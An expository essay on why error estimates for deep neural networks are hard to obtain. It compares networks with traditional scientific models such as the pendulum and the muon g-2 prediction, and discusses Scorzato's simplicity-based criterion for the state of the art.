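# Why error estimation for deep neural networks is hard

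## What an error estimate says and what it assumes

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets from examples. Such networks classify images, translate text and predict the shapes of proteins. An error estimate for a network describes how far its outputs may be from the truth, and how often. Physicists publish error estimates with almost every number, but the practice is much less settled for large networks.

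Some uses of a neural network don't require an error estimate. If a network proposes candidate drugs and a laboratory then tests each one, researchers can rely on the test results. But a real-time safety system leaves no time for a second check, and a bank that screens for fraud may need to know how many cases its network missed. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) argues that estimating error in these cases is difficult for a more fundamental reason than the amount of computation required. Every error estimate rests on assumptions, and the assumptions that scientists make for a traditional scientific model (one with few assumptions and parameters, stated in measurable quantities and tied to established science) are hard to make for a network.

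### A network, its training and its test

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A photograph enters as a list of numbers $x$, the brightness of its pixels. The first layer multiplies this list by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, for instance $\max(z,0)$, to each result. The next layer does the same to what comes out. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, write the whole as

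$$f(x)=A_L\,\sigma(A_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(A_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{L-1})+b_L .$$

The network's adjustable numbers, here called weights, are the entries of the matrices $A$ and the vectors $b$. Large networks have billions of them. The last layer's output becomes a score between 0 and 1, and a score above one half means "dog".

Training starts from $N$ photographs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$ that people supplied. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its label, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss on the examples, $\frac1N\sum_n \ell(f(x_n),y_n)$. Nobody programs the network to look for features such as whiskers or ears. According to *Deep Learning and Model Independence* (2025), the programmer sets the goal, but the way of reaching it comes out of the training.

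Users care about the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, on new photographs. Defining it requires assuming that photographs and labels come from some probability distribution $P$. The usual assumption is that old and new examples are i.i.d., meaning that they are all drawn independently from the same $P$.

Success on the training photographs is a poor guide to the expected loss, because training has adjusted the weights to fit those photographs. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe the standard remedy: holding back part of the labelled data as a test set, choosing the network with the rest, and using the test set once, at the end. The success rate on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future draws from $P$. With 10,000 test photographs, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result in probability) implies a less than one in a thousand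 chance that the estimate is off by two percentage points or more. This guarantee applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample, so an unlucky draw can still mislead. It no longer holds if developers adjust the network after seeing the result and then retest on the same photographs.

### Average error, error on one input, uniform error

Suppose the classifier labels 99% of the test photographs correctly. People draw three conclusions from that figure, but the test supports only one.

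An error estimate of 1% describes the average error of the network $f$, $\Pr[f(X)\neq Y]$, and means that about one in a hundred photographs drawn from the distribution $P$ gets the wrong label. The owner of a particular photograph $x$ wants to know the error on that input, $\Pr[Y\neq f(x)\mid X=x]$. An engineer writing a safety case may want the uniform error, $\sup_x |f(x)-u(x)|$, which is the largest gap between $f$ and the true function $u$ anywhere in the input space, the set of all inputs the network could receive. A bound on the uniform error holds at every input, and so also on average under any distribution, but a bound on the average error does not guarantee the same bound at every input. For example, a network with an average error of 1% could mislabel every black cat in poor light, if such photographs make up 1% of the total.

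*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor tells each patient the range by which a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of all patients and for none of the patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. The doctor cannot promise 95% to each patient individually without assumptions about $P$. A method that achieves this for every possible distribution must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input, because without some assumption of smoothness, the true relationship could change abruptly at exactly that patient. Barber and colleagues then required 95% only within groups that make up at least a tenth of the population. This helped very little, because the ranges are still essentially as wide as if the doctor had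 asked for 99.5% on average across all patients.

In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied two-class problems, such as telling cats from dogs, and intervals for the probability of a label given the input. She required the intervals to be valid for all distributions, but only on average over inputs. If no single input has positive probability, which is a fair idealisation for photographs, the expected length of such an interval has a lower bound that does not depend on the number of examples. The bound is low where labels are nearly certain. But if every photograph were so blurred that it was equally likely to show a cat or a dog, adding more photographs would never shrink the interval to the single point 0.5.

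Researchers have responded by seeking weaker guarantees or making stronger assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists several weaker guarantees, including one for a randomly perturbed copy of the input instead of the input itself. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) instead fixes a class of admissible target functions and takes the largest deviation at the given input among those that agree with the data. For example, if the true function can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then its value at distance $r$ from a noise-free training example with value $y$ is within $Kr$ of $y$. This bound applies to an individual input, but its validity and tightness depend on the assumed $K$.

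The classifier's own score, such as "dog, 0.99", is not a reliable estimate of the chance of error on a particular photograph. Scorzato points out that such scores tend to grow more overconfident as inputs move away from the training data, and that wrong answers with scores above 99% are easy to produce with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed imperceptibly so that the output changes greatly.

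Uniform error is harder still. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 values of a wavy function of a single variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. They also proved that something like this is unavoidable. Let the truth itself be a network with $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, $d$ inputs, $L$ layers of width at most $3d$ and weights no larger than $c$. Any algorithm that guarantees a uniform error of 1/1024 for every such truth needs at least

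$$2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples, even if it may choose where to sample. With $d=15$, $c=2$ and $L=7$ this is about $10^{160}$, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, and a photograph has many more than fifteen pixels. For average squared error the number of samples grows only polynomially with $d$.

The result describes the worst case over a whole class of target functions, and it applies when nothing else is known about the target. By contrast, $m$ exact samples determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$ everywhere. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves a more favorable result for networks with a different $\sigma$, the hyperbolic tangent. If such a network has $P$ weights confined to a suitable bounded set, $2P+1$ generic samples are enough to construct a uniform approximation that is the best possible up to a factor. That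 factor also multiplies any error in the samples, and reaching a small error may still take a very large number of samples.

### Where the errors come from

All three statements depend on a distinction that Scorzato takes from the statistics of physics experiments. Statistical uncertainty is error whose probability distribution is known. All other error is systematic, including random noise whose distribution is unknown. In the cat-and-dog test, the scatter of the success rate around the true accuracy is statistical, provided the draws are i.i.d. Any error that arises because next year's photographs don't come from $P$ is systematic, and a larger test set from this year doesn't help estimate it. Estimating it requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how far the mix of photographs can drift, and that limit is itself uncertain.

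Scorzato sorts errors by source: measurement, the model, approximations to the model, and the fitting of its parameters. Comparing the classifier with a physical law, such as Newton's law of gravitation applied to the planets, helps explain each source.

Measurement error is a source of error that neural networks share with other models of the same phenomenon. Telescope readings are slightly off, photographs are blurred, and tired people label cats as dogs.

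Astronomy offers two examples of model error. When the orbit of Uranus did not match the calculation, astronomers kept Newton's law and questioned the list of planets instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how this led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, and how the same approach failed for Mercury. No extra planet accounted for the drift in Mercury's orbit, which had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity. For the classifier, a similar case to Mercury might be a network that responds to the lawn behind the dog, which works only as long as dogs are on lawns.

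Approximation error arises because the equations for several planets have no simple exact solution, so astronomers calculate the orbits in small numerical steps. Scorzato holds that neural networks avoid this error because they are already in a form that a computer can run. This is nearly right, but Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, point out that computers round every intermediate result, that the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of addition, and that graphics processors do not all add in the same order. The network a computer runs is therefore a slightly different function from the one defined on paper. Defining the model as the program on a given machine preserves Scorzato's claim, but then running the network on different hardware counts as using a different model.

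There remains the fitting of parameters. Newton's law needs the masses of the planets and their positions and velocities on some date. The classifier needs all its weights. The relation between fitting error and model error can be made exact with three functions that Hartmann and Richter define: $f^B$, the best function of any kind; $f^*$, the best that the chosen architecture can represent; and $\hat f_N$, the one in the architecture with the lowest loss on the $N$ training examples. Writing $\mathcal L$ for expected loss,

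$$\mathcal L(\hat f_N)-\mathcal L(f^B)=\big[\mathcal L(\hat f_N)-\mathcal L(f^*)\big]+\big[\mathcal L(f^*)-\mathcal L(f^B)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket is model error in the narrow sense, and a larger network makes it smaller. The left-hand bracket is the fitting error. Networks with far more weights than training examples predict well, despite the traditional expectation that so many parameters would make fitting hopeless, so Scorzato does not count the number of weights itself against them. But their success does not mean that anyone can say how large the fitting error is. Part of it is statistical and comes from noise in the data. The rest is systematic and depends on which of many possible settings the training happened to reach.

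### Why data alone fix no error estimate

One might hope to avoid all these assumptions by letting the data speak, or by allowing for every possible model at once. Philosophers of science have a name for the obstacle: the underdetermination of theory by data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point removes infinitely many of them and leaves infinitely many. Scorzato adds that for any prediction one cares to name, some of the surviving models make it. This takes one line to verify. Let $f$ fit the data $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ exactly, and let $x^*$ be a new input. For any number $c$, the function

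$$g(x)=f(x)+\big(c-f(x^*)\big)\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|x-x_n|^2}{|x^*-x_n|^2}$$

fits the same data just as exactly, because the product is zero at every $x_n$, and it takes the value $c$ at $x^*$. The data cannot tell $f$ from $g$, yet the error of $f$ at $x^*$ is zero if $f$ is the truth and as large as you like if $g$ is.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with eight possible bowls of oatmeal, which differ in three yes-or-no features (temperature, colour and smell). A learner has tasted six. The other two can be tasty or not in four combinations, all consistent with what the learner knows. Whatever the learner predicts for these two bowls, it is entirely right in one combination, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. Averaged over the four combinations, every learning method has an error of one half on the untasted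 bowls, including a method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject the conclusion, which some have drawn, that all learning algorithms are equally good. The averaging gives equal weight to each combination, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Still, any method that predicts from data must favour some possibilities over others, and its guarantees hold relative to that choice. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds a complication for networks, which is that the assumptions machine learning needs become more complex and harder to defend in advance as people apply it to more general problems.

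This may be less of a problem for science as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that scientists seldom just fit curves, so little follows directly from the mathematics. It also reports a reply by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that two theories with identical observable consequences can still differ in support, for instance because only one follows from a more general theory with independent evidence. Both points apply better to Newton's theory than to the classifier, because training a network is fitting a curve to points, and there is usually no general theory of cats and dogs from which the weights follow.

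Universal approximation makes error estimation harder for the classifier. Around 1990 mathematicians proved that, for a wide range of functions $\sigma$, a network with enough units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Scorzato argues that this flexibility undermines reliability, although the theorem can sound like a promise of it, or even of science without theories. If we add a photograph $x^*$ from outside the training set to the data with the label "cat", some setting of the weights fits the enlarged data as closely as one likes. If we label it "dog" instead, another setting fits just as closely. A straight line is not flexible enough to fit both versions this way. The two networks do equally well on the original examples but disagree about $x^*$.

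This does not depend on idealised arithmetic either. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extended universal approximation to networks with rounded numbers. Park and colleagues proved that, for most commonly used activation functions, such networks can exactly represent every function between suitable sets of machine numbers, whatever the order of addition.

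Training may never arrive at the perverse network, even though it exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training arrives at the good one either. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) discusses functions that small networks approximate well but that training cannot recover from a correspondingly small number of samples. When training does reach a sensible function, the architecture, the algorithm and the starting weights must have steered it there. But any claim about where they steer training is a further assumption, and a good fit to the training data is no evidence for it. Grote and colleagues mention that a network trained on pure noise will fit the noise very well and then fail on the next sample.

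A held-out test set partly avoids these problems, because the guarantee that Grote and colleagues describe holds for any function and requires no assumption about which models are plausible. Scorzato treats the success rate on a test set as one more frequentist estimate, which has value only if the model is valid, but that seems too harsh. The guarantee does assume that the data are i.i.d., which no test on past data can establish for future data, and it covers only the average error.

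An error estimate for a network depends on one or both of two assumptions. The first is about which other models might be true instead, since their disagreement with the network measures its possible error. Researchers in established sciences tend to agree on these models, which Scorzato calls the state of the art, but nobody has drawn up a comparable list for networks. The second assumption is about which inputs the tests or proofs cover and why the result should extend to the rest. An estimate from a test set depends heavily on the second assumption and hardly at all on the first. A bound like $Kr$ depends mostly on the first, because it holds at every input as long as the true function belongs to the assumed class.

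## How traditional scientific models obtain their error estimates

Established sciences have to make the same two assumptions, about rival models and about the situations that their tests cover. They have an easier time of it because of the way scientists build their models, and a pendulum is enough to show how. Newton's mechanics gives the time $T$ that a small weight on a string of length $L$ takes for one full swing as

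$$T=2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of a falling body. With $L=1.000$ metre and $g=9.81$ metres per second squared, the period is 2.006 seconds.

### The error bar of a pendulum

The formula has only two parameters, so one can trace how an error in either of them would change the result. If the errors are small and independent, the standard rule is

$$\left(\frac{u_T}{T}\right)^2=\frac14\left(\frac{u_L}{L}\right)^2+\frac14\left(\frac{u_g}{g}\right)^2,$$

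where each $u$ is a standard uncertainty, meaning one standard deviation of the likely error. If the length is good to 2 millimetres and $g$ is known much better than that, the period is good to 0.002 seconds. The same rule would work for a network, but it would need an uncertainty for every weight, and nobody measures a weight separately from the training that produced it.

One can also measure $g$, on the other hand, without a pendulum, by timing the fall of a weight in a vacuum, and the two results must agree. Scorzato regards this requirement as a central difference between traditional models and networks. In traditional science, a parameter must have the same value, within the expected uncertainties, wherever it appears with the same meaning. If the values differ by too much, scientists treat the model as having failed. Developers often start a network from weights trained on other data,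 but further training can change those weights to any value.

Agreement between unrelated experiments helps scientists estimate systematic error. A clock that runs slow distorts every pendulum measurement of $g$ in the same direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error. Measurements with a falling weight have different sources of error. If both methods give the same $g$ to within 0.01, a much larger systematic error would have to affect both about equally, which is unlikely if they share little equipment. This last step is an assumption that a person can examine by listing what the two experiments have in common. Physicists make such comparisons on a large scale for the fundamental constants. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) traces the practice to the American physicist Raymond Birge, who in 1929 began collecting the best current measurements to derive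 one consistent set of values.

The formula also leaves out effects such as air drag and the stretching of the string. Other sciences supply estimates of how much these effects matter. Scorzato calls this support background science, and includes in it logic, mathematics, basic physics, chemistry and the theory of the measuring instruments. He concedes that this is circular, since physicists rely on the laws of physics to build the devices they use to test those laws.

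Finally, the formula holds only for small swings. A wider swing lengthens the period by a fraction of roughly $\theta^2/16$, where $\theta$ is the largest angle from the vertical in radians. This is 0.05% at 5 degrees and about 7% at 60 degrees. A user can therefore measure the angle with a protractor to check whether a pendulum lies within the formula's domain of applicability, and withhold the prediction if it doesn't. Developers almost never state such a domain for a neural network.

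### Estimating the error of a calculation

Few models have a solution as short as the pendulum's. When a computer instead approximates a model's solution on a grid of points, scientists can often estimate the approximation error without knowing the exact solution.

Suppose an engineer calculates some quantity with grid spacing $h$ and gets 1.040. She halves the spacing and gets 1.010. Her method is of second order, which means that for small $h$ its error shrinks with the square of the spacing:

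$$Q(h)=Q+Ch^2+\text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $Q$ is the exact solution of the equations and $C$ is an unknown constant. If she neglects the smaller terms, the two runs give $1.040=Q+Ch^2$ and $1.010=Q+\tfrac14Ch^2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\tfrac34Ch^2=0.030$, so $Ch^2=0.040$. The error of the finer result is a quarter of this, or 0.010, and the best estimate of $Q$ is 1.000.

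This conclusion assumes that both grids are fine enough for the $h^2$ term to dominate, which requires a sufficiently smooth solution and a program without mistakes. If a sharp corner in the problem reduced the method to first order, with an error proportional to $h$, the same two results would imply an error of 0.030 and an exact value of 0.980.

A third run, at a quarter of the original spacing, can help to decide. It should give about 1.0025 if the error is second-order and 0.995 if it is first-order. A result near 1.0025 would be good evidence for the second-order assumption, but not proof, since a still finer grid might reveal a feature of the solution that all three grids were too coarse to show. The procedure also estimates only the approximation error. If the engineer has the wrong equation, refining the grid will not remove the error that causes.

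Scorzato notes that researchers often cannot prove that a simulation based on random sampling has settled on a stable result, but they have practical rules and diagnostic tests that work well enough to use in place of a proof. He sees no comparable set of simple rules for training neural networks, despite considerable effort to find one, so he counts details such as the initial weights among a network's assumptions.

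### The predicted magnetism of the muon

Particle physics has one of the most detailed error budgets in science. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and, like it, acts as a tiny magnet. In suitable units, the simplest theory gives the muon's magnetic strength as exactly 2. Short-lived particles that appear and vanish around the muon raise this slightly. Physicists quote half the excess over 2, called the anomaly, which is about 0.00116592.

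A collaboration called the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative publishes an agreed prediction of the anomaly, calculated from the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gave the first prediction, and an update with the same title (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) replaced it. The values below are in units of $10^{-11}$.

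| Contribution | Aoyama and colleagues, 2020 | Aliberti and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 116,584,718.931 ± 0.104 | 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 |
| Electroweak | 153.6 ± 1.0 | 154.4 ± 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 6,845 ± 40 | 7,045 ± 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 92 ± 18 | 115.5 ± 9.9 |
| **Total prediction** | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| Measured value | 116,592,089 ± 63 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |
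| Measured minus predicted | 279 ± 76 | 38 ± 63 |

Squaring the four uncertainties in a column, adding them and taking the square root gives the uncertainty of the total, apart from rounding.

The electromagnetic part is a series in powers of the fine-structure constant $\alpha\approx1/137$. It begins with $\alpha/2\pi$, and theorists have calculated it up to the $\alpha^5$ term. For the 2020 prediction, they took the value of $\alpha$ from experiments on caesium atoms, which don't involve muons. This part makes up more than 99.99% of the prediction but contributes hardly any of its uncertainty.

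Nearly all the uncertainty comes from hadrons, the particles made of quarks. A photon near the muon can turn briefly into hadrons and back again, an effect called vacuum polarization, and the force between quarks is too strong here for a series like the one in $\alpha$. In 2020 theorists therefore relied on measurements. The largest piece of the effect, known as the leading-order term, is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{3\pi^2}\int\frac{K(s)}{s}\,R(s)\,ds .$$

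$R(s)$ is the rate at which colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons, relative to a standard rate, where $s$ is the square of their energy. $K(s)$ is a known function. More than 70% of the leading-order term comes from collisions that produce two pions, the lightest hadrons.

The two most influential experiments on pion pairs, BaBar and KLOE, disagreed. Aoyama and colleagues calculated the term once without BaBar and once without KLOE, and used half the difference, 28 units, as a systematic uncertainty. They also compared the results of two teams' methods of combining the data, but half of that difference was only 18 units, so they kept the larger figure. The experiments' own errors contributed about the same amount. The result was 6,931 ± 40, which they called "a conservative but realistic assessment".

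Lattice QCD offered another way to calculate the same quantity. It solves the equations of the force between quarks directly, on a grid of points in space and time, and extrapolates to zero spacing much as the engineer did. Aoyama and colleagues listed a lattice average of 7,116 ± 184 but left it out of the prediction because the lattice results were not yet precise or consistent enough. Including it in an average that weights each value by the inverse square of its uncertainty would have raised the 6,931 by only about 8.

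BMW, a group of lattice theorists, then reached a precision of 0.8%. *Dispersive approach to HVP for muon g-2* (2022) put the gap between BMW's result and the collider-based value at 2.1 standard deviations. A new experiment, CMD-3, found a higher rate of pion pairs than earlier experiments had. *New BaBar studies of high-order radiation* (2024) reports that the combined value from BaBar, CMD-3 and decays of the tau particle was 3.8 standard deviations above the value from KLOE's most precise data.

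Aliberti and colleagues found no scientific grounds for rejecting any of the experiments and no meaningful way to average them. They gave no collider-based value for the leading-order term and adopted a new lattice average of 7,132 ± 61.

The accepted value had moved by 201 units, five times the uncertainty stated in the 2020 paper. If that uncertainty had described a normal distribution around the true value, a deviation this large would have had a probability of less than one in a million. Measured against the combined uncertainties of both values, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations. In 2020 the measured anomaly exceeded the prediction by 3.7 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped that this was a sign of undiscovered particles. By 2025 the difference was well within the uncertainty, mostly because the prediction had changed.

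The 2020 error bar carefully accounted for how far the collider experiments then available disagreed with one another. Using it to estimate how far all of them together might be from the truth required assuming that the truth lay near the range of their results. A new experiment and a rival method later put that assumption in doubt. The new error bar is wider than the old one, even though theorists now know more.

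Work in 2026 has supported the change without fully explaining it. *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) combines lattice results with collider data from a low-energy region where the experiments agree, and obtains a value within 0.5 standard deviations of the measured anomaly. *Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2026) argues that correcting the collider data for mixing between the photon and the rho meson, a short-lived hadron, removes most of the gap. In November 2026, *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) still gave the 2025 value as the Standard Model prediction.

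### How often published uncertainties prove too small

The muon is not an isolated case. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed past measurements and recommended values for constants such as the speed of light, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Their surprise index is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old value. If the old uncertainties were right and the errors were normally distributed, the index would be 2%. Henrion and Fischhoff found a range of about 10 to 40%, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

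Some of these errors came from background science. In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged drops of oil move through air. Fifteen years later his value turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002). Henrion and Fischhoff also describe an unexplained case in particle physics. Six measurements of a parameter made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements made since then differ from the mean of those six by about seven standard deviations.

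Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, $x_i\pm u_i$ and $x_j\pm u_j$, he calculated how far apart they were in units of their combined uncertainty:

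$$z_{ij}=\frac{|x_i-x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2}} .$$

The table gives the share of pairs, after weighting, with a $z$ above each threshold.

| Field | $z>1$ | $z>2$ | $z>3$ | $z>5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
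| Expected from a normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Scientists estimated the typical size of their errors fairly well, except in the laboratory comparisons, but they badly underestimated the chance of a large error. In nuclear physics, disagreements of more than five standard deviations were over 50,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. Error estimates were not much better for important quantities, as the row for the physical constants shows, though Newton's gravitational constant accounts for part of that result.

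The laboratory comparisons did worst, perhaps because they were the fairest test. Several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. In physics, by contrast, Bailey found that measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart. He infers that expectations or shared methods bias the results, so some of the agreement in the physics rows probably isn't independent confirmation.

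Large disagreements were much rarer when Bailey looked only at measurements of physical standards, such as mass and length, by six leading national laboratories. The same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, showed no such improvement.

Bailey also explains that large errors survive because researchers cannot change all the apparatus, methods, theory and people at once. They look for systematic error by changing the conditions of an experiment one after another. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered the local trains for the first five years. Electric current leaking from the railway was passing through the collider and altering its magnetic field, which affected measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson.

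A value of $z$ above 5 shows that at least one of the two uncertainties is wrong, but not which one. Bailey's data are also measurements rather than predictions, although many of them depend partly on theory. For instance, one way of measuring the proton's radius requires more than twenty theoretical corrections.

Scientists can at least use a long record of past errors to widen new error bars. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a method that treats the ratio of the true standard deviation to the reported one as uncertain. When the spread of these ratios is fitted to physical measurements, the chance of an error larger than two reported standard deviations rises from 5% to about 25%. For forecasts of energy consumption, it is almost 50%. Weather forecasters do much better. Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest this is because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right.

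### How far networks differ

Even a domain of applicability stated in measurable terms is provisional. Scorzato's example is Newton's laws, which scientists tested for over two centuries before discovering that they do not always hold. Physicists can now estimate the error using relativity, the theory that replaced Newton's. At a speed $v$ well below the speed of light $c$, Newton's formula underestimates momentum by a fraction of about $v^2/2c^2$. This is 5 parts in a billion for the Earth in its orbit and half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light. A physicist in 1850, without relativity, could have listed the speeds at which people had tested the laws, but had no particular reason to expect them to fail at higher speeds.

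Scorzato concludes that the sources of error in networks differ only quantitatively from those in traditional models. Traditional error bars have often turned out to be too small, which supports his conclusion. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, point out that many measurements have no uncertainty estimate at all, and argue that investigating the uncertainty is worthwhile even when it doesn't produce a number. Climate science is one intermediate case, where researchers compare ensembles of complex models.

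One advantage of networks is that their errors can be easier to measure. Like a weather forecaster, the developer of a cat-and-dog classifier can check thousands of outputs against the right answers, and can do it in an afternoon. The muon prediction is a single number, and only a few experiments have measured the quantity precisely enough to test it. The classifier's error bar may well be more trustworthy than the muon prediction's as an estimate of the average error on inputs like those in the test set.

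The consistency of parameters is harder to describe as a matter of degree. If two units in a layer of a network are swapped, together with all the weights leading into and out of them, the network still computes the same function. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every photograph and differ in most of their weights. It makes little sense to compare the value of a particular weight in the two networks, the way one compares the values of $g$ from two experiments, so one can only compare what the networks do.

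An error budget matters most when an estimate fails. Between 2020 and 2025, the electromagnetic, electroweak and light-by-light parts of the muon prediction each moved by roughly their own stated uncertainty. So physicists could see that the trouble lay in vacuum polarization, mainly in the data on pion pairs, and they knew which experiments to repeat. A developer whose classifier starts to mislabel dogs has no such budget, because nobody has divided the classifier's error into separately measurable parts.

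## Which rival models count as the state of the art

The muon theorists of 2020 could state an error bar because they had a short list of alternatives to compare: a calculation without the BaBar data, one without the KLOE data, and two teams' ways of combining the data. A list that is too short leaves errors undetected, as theirs did, but including every conceivable model would make every prediction equally uncertain. Scorzato proposes a rule for choosing which models to include, based on their simplicity and accuracy. He argues that scientists already follow this rule for traditional models, and that it is very hard to apply to networks.

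### Why accuracy is not enough

If accuracy were the only standard, the best theory would be a list of all the experimental reports ever written, which would agree with every observation but predict nothing. Scorzato (2016) gives this example in *A simple model of scientific progress*, then considers whether successful predictions would be a better standard. He imagines a professor who, just before an experiment, gives each of many students a different arbitrary extension of an existing theory. If there are enough students to cover all the possible outcomes, one of them will predict the result by luck.

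A stricter statistical standard doesn't solve this. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, considers a threshold on the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. The threshold would have to be far below $10^{-10}$ to stop lucky guesses from displacing the best theories, but above about one third to permit many of the choices that scientists make without hesitation.

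So scientists must also rely on some standard other than evidence, and Scorzato thinks it is the simplicity of a model's assumptions. There is an old objection to this. Write the laws of any theory as $E_1=0$, $E_2=0$ and so on, and define

$$\Xi=E_1^2+E_2^2+E_3^2+\dots$$

Now "$\Xi=0$" states the whole theory in three characters. If a new symbol can make any theory short, then length seems to mean nothing.

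Scorzato answers that a theory must also specify which quantities people can measure directly. Anyone who writes $\Xi=0$ must either define $\Xi$ in terms of such quantities, which adds back all the characters the short form saved, or treat $\Xi$ itself as directly measurable. Artificial quantities often have gaps in their error bars, but direct measurements do not. For example, no one reports a single thermometer reading as "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees".

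His main example is "grue", a word that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. An emerald is grue if it is green and first seen before a certain future time $t_0$, or blue and first seen later. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. All emeralds seen so far fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". But if someone finds a green emerald within a second of $t_0$, using a clock accurate to a second, the measured colour and time both have ordinary error bars. Described in terms of grue and bleen, the stone is one or the other, with nothing in between, so the error bar splits in two. To keep the same precision, a grue theory must define its terms from colour and time, which makes it longer.

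### The definitions

Let $P(\mathcal M)$ be all the assumptions of a model $\mathcal M$. They include the values of its parameters, the background science, the limits of its domain and the list of quantities it treats as directly measurable. Two formulations are equivalent, written $\mathcal M'\equiv\mathcal M$, if each translates logically into the other and everything measurable in one is measurable in the other, with the same precision and outcome. The epistemic complexity of the model is the length of its shortest equivalent formulation in any language:

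$$\mathcal C(\mathcal M)=\min_{\mathcal M'\equiv\mathcal M}\text{length}\,[P(\mathcal M')].$$

Simplicity is the inverse of this number. Nobody can compute the number exactly, because no general procedure can tell whether a given text is the shortest possible. Scientists have to estimate it from the ordinary formulation, which gives an upper limit.

The rule for preferring one model to another applies to a topic, meaning a given set of empirical questions. Let $a_i(\mathcal M)$ be the model's accuracy on question $i$. Model A is better than model B if

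$$\mathcal C(A)\le\mathcal C(B)\quad\text{and}\quad a_i(A)\ge a_i(B)\ \text{for every } i,$$

and at least one of these inequalities is strict. The state of the art on the topic consists of every model that no other model beats in this sense. All other models are obsolete. Economists call such a set a Pareto frontier. Progress happens when a model drops out of the state of the art for good.

Here is a case with four models, where for simplicity a single error rate stands for accuracy.

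| Model | Length in characters | Error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5% | State of the art, because no other model is as short |
| B | 3,000 | 3% | State of the art, because no shorter model is as accurate |
| C | 4,000 | 3% | Obsolete, because B is equally accurate and shorter |
| D | 1,000,000,000 | 1% | State of the art, because no other model is as accurate |

In the 2025 version of the rule, Scorzato adds that a difference counts only if it exceeds the uncertainty of the estimates. This could keep C in the state of the art. If people can estimate the length of a model only to within a factor of two, the difference between 3,000 and 4,000 characters is too small to matter, and scientists should keep both models. But if C is simply B with an extra assumption, C is certainly longer than B.

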